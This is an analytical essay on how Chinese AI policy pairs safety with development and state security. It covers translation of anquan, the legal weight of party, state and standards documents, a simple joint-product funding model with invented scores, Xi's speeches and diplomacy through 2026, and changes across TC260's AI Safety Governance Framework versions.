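# How Chinese policy ties AI safety to development and state security

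## What the Chinese terms mean and what a joint product is

AI safety policy in China consists of the Communist Party decisions, state plans, laws, regulations, technical standards and voluntary guidance that the authorities use to try to limit harm from artificial intelligence. They usually pair safety with economic development, social stability and state security rather than treating it as an aim of its own. Their standard phrase for this approach is "equal emphasis on development and security" (发展和安全并重). The phrase appears in the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles for international governance that Xi Jinping announced in October 2023. Officials repeated it a year later in the non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework ("the Framework"), which they have since revised.

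Analysts outside China disagree about what "safety" means in Chinese AI policy. Some think it mostly means control, both over what AI systems may tell Chinese users and over anything that could threaten the Party. Others think the policy has expanded to cover catastrophic risk, meaning very large-scale harm such as mass-casualty misuse of AI or an advanced system acting outside human direction that people cannot readily stop. Much of the disagreement is about evidence, but some of it comes from how the Chinese terms are translated.

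### One word for safety and security

The word *anquan* (安全) is hard to translate because it means both "safety" and "security". English speakers usually use "safety" for protection from accidents and "security" for protection from enemies. The Chinese terms for national security (国家安全), cybersecurity (网络安全), food safety and workplace safety all end in *anquan*.

Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, explains that one Chinese phrase can refer to the extreme risks that Western researchers call AI safety, to the protection of models against hackers, or to content security, which means keeping a model's output within what Chinese law and the Party permit. Only context shows which meaning is intended. For years, senior Party leaders asked for AI that is "safe/secure, reliable and controllable". Sheehan judges from the surrounding text that they were thinking about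 national security and China's sovereign control over the technology, though a reader used to the Western literature would naturally take the words as a worry about losing control of advanced systems.

Translators have not settled on one English translation of *anquan*. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank inside the industry ministry that also tests AI models, published a white paper on AI *anquan* in 2018. Stanford's DigiChina project translated it as *Key Chinese Think Tank's "AI Security White Paper" (Excerpts)* (2019). When CAICT published a new report on the subject in 2025, the translator Jeffrey Ding used both words in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. The difference between the two English titles comes from the translators, since CAICT used *anquan* throughout. Chinese AI companies used "safety and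 security" in the English text of a pledge they signed in December 2024, where, as the China Media Project points out, the Chinese title has *anquan* once.

A more consequential case is the name of the body that represents China among the world's AI safety institutes, the government-backed organisations that test advanced models. It appeared just before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, with the English name China AI Safety and Development Association. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) translates the Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, directly as the China AI Development and Safety Research Network. The official English name therefore moves safety ahead of development. It also turns a research network into an association, which sounds more like a single institution than the consortium of existing universities, laboratories and think tanks that DigiChina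 found. A translator could also defensibly have written "Development and Security", which would probably lead a foreign reader to take the body for an arm of the security services.

None of these versions is a mistranslation. DigiChina thinks the intended meaning was clearly AI safety in the context of the international summits. But its analysts also call *anquan* a loaded term in official Chinese, because balancing it against development is one of Xi's core messages, so they were not surprised that one institution is in charge of both. The word order that looks like a mistake in the English name is the usual order of the formula in Chinese.

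### Where the formula comes from

Xi set out the pairing of development and security on 15 April 2014, at the first meeting of the Party's new Commission for National Security. It was part of his "overall national security concept" (总体国家安全观), which other translators call the "holistic approach" or the "Total National Security Paradigm". According to the official English text, Xi's *A Holistic Approach to National Security* (2025), he told the commission that development is the foundation of security and security is a precondition for development. As an example, he said that a country has to be prosperous to build a strong army, and needs the army to stay safe.

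He also listed eleven kinds of security: political, territorial, military, economic, cultural, social, science and technology, information, ecological, resource and nuclear. Xi called the people's security the ultimate goal, political security the "fundamental task" and economic security the foundation. Political security here means, above all, the Party's hold on power. In a second speech on the subject in February 2017, Xi said that upholding Party leadership is fundamental to national security. The official English translation of 国家安全 is "national security", but "state security" often better describes what Chinese officials include in it.

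In the 2017 speech, Xi also asked officials to prevent serious transport accidents, fires and accidents involving hazardous chemicals, alongside their work on cyber defence and public order. His list covers both ordinary accident prevention and the survival of the regime, so *anquan* in a Party text can refer to political control, safety in the engineer's sense, or both. An AI system that failed inside a chemical plant would fit the list, and so would a chatbot that criticised the Party.

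For several years the pairing appeared mostly in security policy. The Center for Strategic Translation's *Uphold the Integration of Development and Security* traces how it then moved into economic planning. Local officials had long measured their success by growth in output. Party leaders came to think that this had produced corruption, pollution and a dangerous dependence on foreign technology, and by the late 2010s planners were writing the security slogan into economic documents.

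The decisive endorsement came in October 2020, when the Party's Central Committee approved its proposal for the 14th Five-Year Plan (2021–2025) at a plenum, or full meeting. *Proposal of the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party* (2020), translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), includes "coordinate development and security" in the plan's guiding ideology and "handle both development and security well" among its principles. A few lines after the second phrase, the committee calls for development that unites quality, structure, scale, speed, efficiency and "safety". The translator used both "security" and "safety" for the same Chinese word, *anquan*, within one paragraph.

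*Threading the Needle* (Pei 2021) lists the main elements of economic "security" in the 14th plan: self-sufficiency in science and technology, dependable supply chains, growth based on domestic demand, and enough food and energy. A 2022 Party study manual, introduced by editors at the Center for Strategic Translation, also applies the term to society, defending measures against inequality as protection from political polarisation and "the rupture of the social fabric". On technology, the manual warns of "strangleholds" (卡脖子), the points in a supply chain where a foreign government could cut Chinese firms off from something they need. It compares development and security to the two wings of a bird or the two wheels of a cart.

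The translators caution that most of the programmes the manual defends on security grounds already existed, with other justifications. The editors could not tell whether security was a real motive or whether officials had learned that invoking danger was the easiest way to win over a reluctant bureaucracy and a security-minded leader. The same doubt applies outside economics, including to AI, where an official who calls a programme a safety measure may be describing its purpose or may be using the label to get it funded.

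The formula remains in the current plan. *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, translated by EUCLERA, a project on Chinese legal reform, lists "Ensuring both development and security" among its core principles and has a separate part on state, economic and public security. Economic development also remains the plan's "central task". Pei (2025), writing about the Party's proposal for this plan, gives more weight to security and describes a continuation of the "security-centered development strategy" of October 2020.

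Officials would probably deny that these two descriptions are in tension. Sheehan reports a long-standing Party saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. By that reasoning, almost any programme that makes China richer or more advanced contributes to *anquan*, including one to build more powerful AI. A reader can therefore learn almost nothing about priorities from the phrase alone.

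### Who issues what, and what binds a developer

Chinese AI documents differ enormously in legal force, and English summaries often flatten the difference by calling all of them "rules". Roughly, from the top:

| Type of document | Who issues it | Effect on an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Party decision | Central Committee of the Communist Party | No direct duty; officials must turn it into policy |
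| Five-year plan | The Party proposes, the government drafts, the National People's Congress approves | Little direct duty; steers budgets and ministries |
| Law | The National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Binding, with penalties |
| Ministry rules | The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and other ministries | Binding on the services they cover, with penalties |
| National standard | The state standards authorities; committees of experts write the text | Often voluntary on paper, sometimes compulsory in practice |
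| Framework or ethical norms | Standards committees, expert committees of ministries | Advisory |

A document's position in this table doesn't show how useful it is to a developer. In July 2024 another Party plenum called for the country to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence", in the official English. Sheehan's more literal version is "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system." The official wording makes safety the purpose, while the literal one could describe a regulatory system with several purposes. Few documents in China carry more political authority than a plenum decision, but no company could break this clause, because it sets a direction for ministries and imposes no requirements on companies.

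The CAC, which regulates the internet and online content, makes the rules that companies have to follow. Its first two sets of AI rules covered recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, and required "safety/security evaluations" from providers. Sheehan found that these evaluations were meant to prevent politically sensitive content and violations of citizens' economic and social rights. At about the same time, in September 2021, an expert committee of the Ministry of Science and Technology published ethical norms that called for AI to remain "always under human control". Human control is a central concern of AI safety researchers, but these norms were not binding and came from a single ministry, while the binding rules of the period dealt with content. Quoting the strongest sentence from a Chinese document without saying what type of document it is can therefore badly mislead readers.

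As for statutes, the newsletter AI Safety in China saw no rush to pass a general AI law in the legislative plans of 2025.

TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, writes many of China's AI standards. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls it China's most influential AI standards body. A recommended standard is not binding by itself, but before a company can legally launch a model to the public in China, it has to file the model with the CAC (备案) and, as the China Media Project explains, pass the CAC's standards. For example, the standard for generative AI services that took effect in November 2025 requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions that the developer updates every month. A developer who ignored this could not legally launch its model to the public. CSET's introduction to its translation of an earlier version describes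 the processes as ones that Chinese AI companies "must adopt".

The Framework also comes from TC260, and its advisory label is accurate. The newsletter Geopolitechs, in *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, calls the first version a governance "toolbox" rather than hard law and sees its main value in preparing for more detailed rules. China's national computer emergency response team organised the writing of the second version with research institutes and companies, under the CAC's guidance. A risk described in the Framework could later enter a standard and, through it, the filing process. Until then, developers don't have to act on it.

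### Joint products

If officials want both safety and development, they can pay for work that delivers both. Economists use the term "joint product" when one activity yields two or more benefits. *Easy Riders, Joint Production, and Public Goods* (Cornes and Sandler, 1984) is the standard treatment of the case where one benefit goes to the buyer and the other to everybody.

In their model a person buys a single good. Each unit produces a fixed amount, β, of something that only the buyer enjoys, and a fixed amount, γ, of something that the whole community enjoys. For one more unit, the buyer would pay β times the value he puts on the private output plus γ times the value he puts on the public one. He counts the benefit to other people only as far as he cares about them.

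Cornes and Sandler use NATO as their example. A nuclear arsenal deters attacks on the whole alliance, and a new member can share in the deterrence without reducing it for the others. Conventional forces mainly protect the country that owns them, since its government can withdraw them and send them elsewhere. If deterrence were the only output, each ally would be tempted to spend less whenever the others spent more. They call this an "easy ride", because the ally usually still pays something. Joint outputs weaken this temptation. A country may even spend more when its allies do, if more of the public output makes the private output more valuable to it. They report a test on nine NATO members that supported this prediction for the period after the alliance adopted a strategy in which nuclear and conventional forces depended on each other.

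A lower chance of an AI catastrophe is a public output in this sense. A government that makes a runaway AI system or an engineered pandemic less likely also protects people in other countries that contributed nothing, so each government has a reason to leave the work to others. Reliable products, faster growth and tighter control over online content are private outputs from a government's point of view, because it keeps the benefits.

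A stripped-down version of the model is enough for thinking about research budgets. Suppose that a funder values a project at

V = b + w × r

where b is the benefit the funder wants for itself, r is the project's reduction of catastrophic risk, and w is the weight the funder gives to that reduction. At w = 0 the funder ignores catastrophic risk. At w = 1 it values a point of risk reduction as highly as a point of its own benefit.

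Three projects serve as examples. The first is a set of permission controls for agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools. The controls limit which files an agent may open or which payments it may make. The second is a filter that screens a chatbot's output for forbidden political and indecent content. The third is research on how people could oversee systems more capable than themselves. All the scores given to these projects are invented.

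| Project | Own benefit (b) | Risk reduction (r) | Value at w = 0.2 | Value at w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent permission controls | 8 | 2 | 8.4 | 10 |
| Content filter | 7 | 0 | 7.0 | 7 |
| Oversight of more capable systems | 1 | 9 | 2.8 | 10 |

If the weight on catastrophe, w, is low, the oversight research scores far below the other two, although it would reduce catastrophic risk far more than both of them together. It scores higher than the content filter only when 1 + 9w is greater than 7, that is, when w exceeds two thirds, and it equals the permission controls only at w = 1.

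Suppose each project costs 5, also an invented figure, and the funder pays for any project worth more than it costs. At w = 0.2, the funder buys the permission controls and the filter, spending 10 for 2 points of risk reduction. If none of the projects brought any private benefit, their values would be 0.4, 0 and 1.8, and the funder would buy nothing. So the joint benefits raise total spending, and in this example they also pay for some protection that nobody would otherwise have bought. But they direct half of the money to a filter that does not change catastrophic risk, while the most protective project gets none.

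The model is crude because it puts regime stability and human survival on one scale and treats w as fixed. In Cornes and Sandler's version, a buyer normally values an extra unit of the public output less as other people supply more of it, so a government's w could fall because foreign laboratories were already doing the work. It could also rise if officials came to believe a disaster was close. The filter's score of zero is an assumption about this particular filter, and one that blocked instructions for making a pathogen would deserve a higher score.

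Even so, the arithmetic shows why outsiders find it hard to infer what Chinese officials care about from what they fund. At these prices, a funder that does not care about catastrophe at all (w = 0) buys the same two projects as one that cares a fair amount (w = 0.4). A funder pays for the oversight research only when w exceeds four ninths, so one that pays for it must care about the risk, but one that does not may still care somewhat. Knowing the total spending on AI *anquan* would not help either, because all three projects could go under that name.

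## The official case that safety and development support each other

Chinese leaders say that AI safety and development make each other possible. They argue that people will use AI they trust, and that a country with a strong AI industry has the means to protect itself and need not rely on its rivals. Officials have made this case mostly in speeches and diplomatic texts between October 2023 and November 2026. They reuse so much wording from one text to the next that small changes are worth noticing.

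### The Global AI Governance Initiative

Xi announced the Initiative on 18 October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing, one day after the United States tightened its limits on selling advanced AI chips to China. Only a few of the Initiative's eleven proposals concern technical safety, meaning whether a system does what its developers intend, resists misuse and stays under human control.

| Subject of the proposal | What China asks for | Technical safety? |
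|---|---|---|
| Development | AI that raises human wellbeing and helps with problems such as climate change | No |
| Sovereignty and disinformation | Suppliers obey the law of each country they sell to; nobody uses AI to manipulate opinion or interfere abroad | Only as political misuse |
| Terrorism, crime and war | Joint action against misuse by terrorists and criminals; caution in military AI | Partly |
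| Technological blocs | No ideological lines, exclusive groups or coercive limits on the AI supply chain | No |
| Testing and control | Tests graded by risk; explainable, predictable systems under human control | Yes |
| Governance technology | Better tools for governing AI, including AI that guards against AI risks | Yes |

The other five proposals deal with privacy, discrimination, ethics review, wide participation in governance and a stronger voice for developing countries.

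The proposal on testing and control would be familiar to a safety engineer. It is addressed partly to developers and calls for AI to "always" remain under human control. But it does not specify who would run the tests, how risk levels would be defined, or what should happen to a system that fails.

A single proposal covers both sovereignty and disinformation, and it requires suppliers to obey local law, whatever that law is. So a foreign chatbot that gave Chinese users an accurate account of the 1989 crackdown in Beijing would breach the principle even if it were working properly.

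In the Chinese text of the opening proposal, human wellbeing is the goal (目标) of AI development and protecting 社会安全 is its premise (前提), so safety is a condition on pursuing that goal. The official English translates 社会安全 as "social security", which sounds like pensions; "public safety" would be closer.

### From the 2024 plenum to the 2025 Action Plan

The Party argues less in its decisions than in its diplomacy. In the plenum decision of July 2024, the clause on AI safety supervision sits in a passage on public security, next to workplace accidents, food and drug safety, biosecurity and cybersecurity. Elsewhere, the Central Committee lists AI among the strategic industries it wants to promote, and in a passage on managing the internet it asks for better mechanisms to develop and manage generative AI. The decision thus treats AI separately as an industry, a source of online content and a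 hazard, and does not tell officials what to do when these priorities conflict.

In April 2025 Xi led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the two dozen officials at the top of the Party. He told them that AI brought unprecedented opportunities and risks. He called for self-reliance in chips and basic software, and for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Chinese commentators still quote one sentence from the session, including in 上观新闻's *人工智能的四个“时代之问”中国如何作答* (2026), an article by a law scholar at Tongji University in Shanghai. In that sentence, which is about building the industry, Xi calls for self-reliance and an emphasis on applications, and then for AI to develop in a "beneficial, safe and fair" direction.

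The diplomatic text with the most technical content came three months later, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang opened the conference with a call for more international agreement on balancing development and safety. The organisers then released a Global AI Governance Action Plan of 13 proposals. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter from a Beijing-based consultancy on AI safety, picks out its safety provisions:

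- risk assessments, with emergency response
- shared platforms for safety tests that countries would recognise mutually
- a global framework for sharing information about threats
- more research spending on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), transparency and safety
- ways to trace misuse
- safety guidelines for open-source communities

The plan is much more detailed than the single testing proposal of 2023. If governments carried it out, a model that passed a test in Shanghai would not need to repeat the test in Singapore. But Concordia AI points out that the plan was issued in the conference's name, not directly by the central government, and that there is no public list of the bodies responsible for implementing it. The plan is therefore better evidence of what Chinese officials are willing to endorse in public than of what any ministry has to do.

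### Xi's speech of July 2026

Premiers opened the conference in 2024 and 2025, but Xi came himself in 2026. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) asked how people should live with machines that begin to think, how they can guarantee *anquan* when algorithms take part in decisions, how governance can keep up when technology challenges ethics, and how everyone can benefit when the gap between rich and poor countries keeps widening.

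Xi made four proposals, the first of which was on innovation. He called AI a new engine of world growth and asked for open-source development and wide industrial use. In the second, on risk, he said governments should take "inherent and secondary risks" seriously, build legal, monitoring, early-warning and emergency systems, prevent abuse and keep AI under human control. The other two were on respect for different civilisations and on global governance centred on the United Nations.

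Much of the passage on risk repeats what Xi had told the Politburo fifteen months earlier, now addressed to every country. He also objected to "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and to putting one country's security above another's, probably referring to American export controls. The objection is awkward because Xi's own doctrine lists eleven kinds of security, though he would presumably answer that China's list does not stop other countries from buying chips.

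Later in the speech he said that China wants AI, "this fine steed", to gallop with speed and stability. 央视网's *联播+丨面对AI时代之问 习近平以三喻作答* (2026), a commentary on the website of the state broadcaster CCTV, explains that speed stands for development and stability for safety, and that neither may be neglected. Markets and incentives make the horse run, and laws and ethical rules are the reins, though the commentary does not extend the image to rules slowing development.

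The official English translation changes Xi's emphasis in a few places. He said in Chinese that China always gives equal weight to development and security (发展和安全并重). In the English version, China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development", which drops the claim of equality and makes him sound more concerned with safety. Near the end, he said in Chinese that the faster AI advances, the more promptly people must improve the measures against loss of control. The English version makes him sound less concerned by reducing this to a general promise to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". The Chinese sentence ties the amount of protection to the speed of progress, which the standard formula does not do.

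### What the World AI Cooperation Organization is for

This diplomacy produced the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Li proposed it at the 2025 conference. Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* reports that Xi promoted it at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit that November, saying it could set governance rules and make AI a public good for all countries. Governments signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026, the day before Xi's Shanghai speech, and 央视网 counts 29 founding members.

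In 2025, Chinese official media listed three goals for the organisation: to deepen cooperation on innovation, to close the gap in access to AI, and to coordinate governance so that AI is beneficial. None of the three mentions *anquan*. The Tongji scholar in 上观新闻 describes two equal pillars, development cooperation and governance coordination. Safety work could fall under the second, and a standing organisation might eventually take responsibility for the testing platforms in the 2025 Action Plan. But its stated purpose is much closer to that of a development agency than to that of an institute that tests models for dangerous capabilities.

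The offers Xi made alongside it fit that description. Over five years, China will provide 5,000 training places for people from developing countries, build AI application centres with six regional groupings, and help 30 countries use MAZU, a weather-warning system that runs on AI. MAZU may well save lives, but it does nothing about the risks of AI itself. On the same day, according to 央视网's *焦点访谈｜从这场大会，读懂人工智能"时代之问"的中国答案* (2026), China released two more action plans, one on cooperation in data, computing power and governance, and another on ethics that includes sorting AI risks by type and severity.

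*Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao, 2026), a Fudan University report for the same conference, gives the most developed scholarly defence of this approach. Yao argues that a few countries and companies hold most of the computing power, data and standards, so poorer countries risk remaining suppliers of data and buyers of products made elsewhere. On this view, a country that cannot build or inspect AI cannot govern it safely. This argument links development to safety more strongly than the steed metaphor does.

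### The November 2026 meetings

China also pairs safety with development in its talks with the United States. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the two countries agreed in May to hold a government dialogue, which a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson described as a way to promote both development and governance. In September, Xi and Donald Trump agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the Chinese foreign ministry as saying the dialogue is meant for exchanging views on AI's "risks and benefits".

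China and the US treat their dialogue on AI as part of their economic relationship. According to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent chaired the first round in September, and officials prepared the next round, set for 27 November, as part of the trade talks.

Between those rounds China hosted APEC in Shenzhen, and Xi's emphasis varied with his audience. Gulf News' *Chinese President calls for stronger AI cooperation at APEC CEO Summit 2026* (2026) reports that on 18 November he presented AI cooperation to business leaders as a way to turn innovation into growth. The next day he told Trump that their countries should work together to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI always under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent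 said afterwards that the two presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes that agreement.

The APEC documents focus heavily on growth. China had proposed a statement that combined wider use of AI with action against unsafe development, according to El Balad's *أبيك" يشدد على الاستخدام الآمن والموثوق للذكاء الاصطناعي لدعم النمو الشامل* (2026). According to Профиль's *Декларация саммита АТЭС не упоминает украинский конфликт и ситуацию вокруг Ирана* (2026), the 21 economies support an APEC AI initiative for 2026–2030 in their leaders' declaration, which also mentions data leaks, online fraud and illegal uses of AI. ABC Color had expected China to push AI regulation, but its *Seguridad energética o cadenas de suministro, las claves de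 la cumbre* (2026) found only praise for the forum's existing efforts. This outcome is weak evidence of Chinese priorities, since APEC is an economic forum and the United States had to agree to every line.

The same week, a reporter asked a Chinese spokesperson about an AI declaration by the United States and nine other countries. The spokesperson rejected ideological lines and "closed, exclusive" circles in AI, as 第一财经's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理 不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026) reports. This repeated the old complaint about blocs, in wording very close to that of the Initiative three years earlier.

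### The argument in steps

The pieces of the official case are scattered across these texts. Put in order, they make an argument like this:

1. People and companies adopt AI when they trust it, and they trust it when it is safe. So safety raises growth.
2. Growth pays for security, and better technology supplies better tools for it.
3. A serious AI failure would cause disorder and turn the public against the technology. So preventing failures protects both public order and growth.
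4. A country that depends on foreign AI can lose access to it. So building a domestic industry is itself a security measure.
5. Therefore work on either aim serves the other.

The link between trust and adoption is mostly an assertion. Xi opens his proposal on risk in the 2026 speech by saying that AI should be humanity's "trusted tool", but he does not argue that trusted systems sell better or give an example of one that did. The claim is plausible for ordinary products, such as diagnostic software, where a hospital wants a low error rate and can measure it. It is much weaker for rare disasters, because customers cannot observe a small chance of catastrophe and have little reason to pay a supplier for reducing it.

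Xi argued in 2014, using the army as his example, that growth pays for security. He mostly leaves that connection unstated for AI. In Shanghai he put China's core AI industries at more than a trillion yuan but did not mention what share of that might go to safety. The Initiative offers one way development could support safety, by proposing to use AI against AI risks. A more capable model could, for instance, search another system's code for weaknesses. But more capable models also create more risks to guard against, and Xi concedes this when he says that faster progress makes measures against loss of control more urgent.

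On failure and backlash, the texts list abuse, malicious use and loss of control, and call for emergency response systems, but they do not describe an accident and trace its consequences. The rules show the concern with disorder more clearly. The Tongji scholar notes that regulators require a safety assessment before launch for models with "public opinion attributes and social mobilisation capability" (舆论属性和社会动员能力). This condition covers systems that could stir up a crowd. A model that could help somebody build a weapon would meet this condition only if it also reached the public.

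The official case is strongest on dependence. American chip controls show that a supplier can withdraw technology, and Yao explains how a country without its own computing power or trained people ends up following other countries' rules. But this argument is only about the supply of technology. A model trained on Chinese chips can deceive its users or leak their data just as easily as one trained on American chips.

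The argument also applies to China's own customers. Yao says that cooperation should not create new forms of dependency, and cites Malaysia as a success, describing it as the first country in Southeast Asia with a "sovereign" AI system covering everything from hardware to applications. One of the companies behind it uses Chinese AI chips and models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. The models are open-weight, so anyone can download and modify them. Malaysia could keep running its copies whatever Beijing decided, but Beijing could still block the supply of replacement chips.

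Together these steps show that some safety work helps growth and some growth helps safety, which is enough to justify spending on both. They do not show that the aims never conflict, since a safety measure, like the oversight research in the earlier example, could reduce risk without attracting customers or preventing unrest.

Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist who briefed the Politburo at its April 2025 session, has described a conflict between speed and safety. According to Concordia AI, he warned at the July 2025 World AI Conference that faster deployment may bring countries or companies a temporary strategic advantage but would probably weaken human oversight and make systems harder to explain.

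### What "equal emphasis" leaves open

Suppose a laboratory has finished a powerful model and can release it now or test it for another six months. The scores below are invented.

| Option | Development | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 10 | 4 |
| Test for six months | 6 | 7 |

Two readings of "equal emphasis" lead to opposite decisions here. One is to give both aims the same weight and add their scores. Releasing now totals 14 and testing totals 13, so the laboratory releases. The other is to let neither aim fall far behind, by choosing the option whose lower score is higher. The lower score is 4 for releasing now and 6 for testing, so the laboratory waits.

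Chinese speakers, too, use "equal emphasis" to draw attention to either development or safety, depending on which they think is missing. In Yao's report, the phrase names a new stage in which access and industrial use become more prominent, and governments no longer discuss only how to prevent risks. In September 2026, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun used it in response to questions about American warnings of catastrophe, to show that China takes the dangers seriously (ETV Bharat, *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings*, 2026).

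Defenders can fairly answer part of this criticism by pointing out that no government specifies in a diplomatic statement how much growth it would trade for safety, and that regulators everywhere settle such conflicts case by case. The official theory is also, strictly speaking, compatible with such conflicts. Both CCTV and the Tongji scholar call the relationship "dialectical", which in Marxist usage means that two things oppose and depend on each other.

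They also have a more specific reply, which the scholar puts as 守牢安全底线，放开创新上限 (hold the safety floor firmly and lift the ceiling on innovation). He contrasts this with a European approach that puts safety first and an American one that leaves more to the market. His article is commentary, but officials also use the idea of a floor. Xi spoke in Shanghai of strengthening the 安全底线 (literally "safety bottom line"), and Guo promised to hold on to it. The Initiative's distinction between a goal and a premise has the same structure.

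With a safety floor, the laboratory can decide by choosing the option with the most development, *d*, among those whose safety, *s*, is at least a minimum *s\**. If the minimum is 5, only testing qualifies, so the laboratory waits. If it is 3, both options qualify, so the laboratory releases now. This rule makes sense for harms so large that no amount of growth would make up for them, and companies can predict which options are allowed.

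But it makes the whole disagreement about where to set *s\**, the minimum level of safety. No economic benefit can justify a release below that minimum, and extra safety above it has no value unless it also helps development, however little it would cost. Officials have described the minimum as human control, no abuse, and AI that is "safe, reliable and controllable". A laboratory cannot tell from those words whether its model scores 3 or 5, or how anyone should measure the score.

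A fixed minimum also fits poorly with Xi's statement that faster progress demands prompter protection, which implies that the minimum should rise as models improve. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, has proposed a similar idea, the "45-degree law". It holds that safety should advance in proportion to capability, so a laboratory whose models had advanced faster in capability than in safety would have safety work to catch up on. Huo Fupeng, who heads a centre at China's main planning agency, praised the idea at the 2025 conference as a leading example of Chinese thinking on frontier safety, but did not present it as a requirement.

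## The three versions of the AI Safety Governance Framework

The AI Safety Governance Framework is an official catalogue of AI risks and recommended measures against them. TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, has published a new version every September since 2024. The Framework has to name specific hazards, whereas a leader's speech can promise to balance development and safety without naming any. Its list therefore shows what Chinese officials count as an *anquan* problem, and each revision shows what they thought the previous version lacked.

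All three versions of the AI Safety Governance Framework follow the same basic order. Each states its principles, lists the risks, proposes technical countermeasures, suggests what authorities and industry should do, and gives guidance to people who build or use AI.

### Who writes it, and why a company might follow it

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) came out on 9 September 2024, in Chinese and in the committee's own English version. Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) came out on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's national cybersecurity week.

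The CAC, the regulator responsible for online content, guided the work on the third version. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that TC260 brought together research institutes, companies and specialist bodies, including the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own Data and Technology Support Centre. A Korean commentary, OhmyNews's *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을...*, counts 26 institutes, universities and companies. The involvement of the CAC and its staff probably helps to explain why the framework covers content risks alongside technical ones.

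State media tend to leave out the committee in English. Lin (2025), in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, credits "the Chinese government" with drafting version 2.0, and China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) says the government issued version 3.0. This is defensible given the CAC's role, but it makes a committee's advice sound like a government order.

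Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in a CCTV interview that the Framework is guidance, not compulsory law, but that regulators can use it as a ruler (尺子) when they assess a company (杭州网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). He added that companies that follow it voluntarily will earn more trust from customers.

Wen's first reason is more convincing, because a company that needs the CAC's approval to launch a model has an interest in knowing what standard the CAC will use to judge it. His second reason applies the official argument about trust and adoption to a single company, but he gives no evidence that customers know or care which companies follow the Framework.

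The guidance can also become standards. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, expected this to happen with version 2.0. Its *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* notes that TC260 was already inviting experts to help write a national standard on how to classify and grade AI applications. In a CCTV report that appears in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance said industry bodies could also collect case studies, pass on incident reports, and bring users and security firms together to write group standards, some of which might later become national ones.

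### The opening principles

Versions 1.0 and 3.0 begin with nearly the same three commitments. TC260 puts equal emphasis on development and security, gives priority to innovative development, and makes risk prevention both the starting point and the goal. In the Chinese text of version 3.0, promoting AI innovation is the 第一要务 ("first task"), and preventing and defusing risk is the 出发点和落脚点 (literally "the point of setting out and the point where the foot lands"). The committee's English text of version 1.0 has "starting point and ultimate goal" in the same place.

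Taken literally, these commitments conflict, because two aims can't have equal emphasis if one of them is the first task. They could be reconciled if development is the first task of AI policy as a whole and preventing risk is the purpose of this document. But the document doesn't explain it that way, and it may simply place approved phrases next to each other.

Version 2.0 almost certainly kept the ranking too. SESEC reports that TC260 retained the overall structure in 2025, including the principles, and that the most significant changes were to the classification and grading of risks. The drafters are also unlikely to have dropped the priority for innovation in 2025 and restored it a year later.

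Around this stable core, TC260 changed a good deal between 2024 and 2026:

| Subject | Principles of 1.0 (2024) | Principles of 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| State interests | Safeguard "national sovereignty, security and development interests" | No such clause in the opening paragraph |
| Harms that call for timely action | Threats to national security, the public interest and individual rights | Threats to the public's rights, the public interest, national security, and human survival and development |
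| Catastrophic risk | No mention | Study guidelines, by consensus, for responding to it |
| Loss of control | No separate principle | A fifth principle, on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control |
| Room for experiment | An "inclusive approach" to research and use | Regulatory sandboxes, which leave room for trial and error |
| International work | Open platforms for cooperation | The same, with the World AI Cooperation Organization as an example |

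TC260 now lists the survival of humanity as something that can require action, which it did not do in the principles of 2024. But the first two rows don't establish a shift from protecting the state to protecting humanity, because national security is still on the list of harms, and in version 3.0 the order may only run from the smallest group to the largest. The framework also keeps its sovereignty language. OhmyNews reports that the appendix on trustworthy AI includes "respect for national sovereignty" and a right not to be forced to take sides.

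The short clause on catastrophic risk (灾难性风险) proposes to "actively study" guidelines that everyone could agree on, which implies that no such guidelines exist yet. It doesn't define a catastrophe or make anyone responsible for preventing one.

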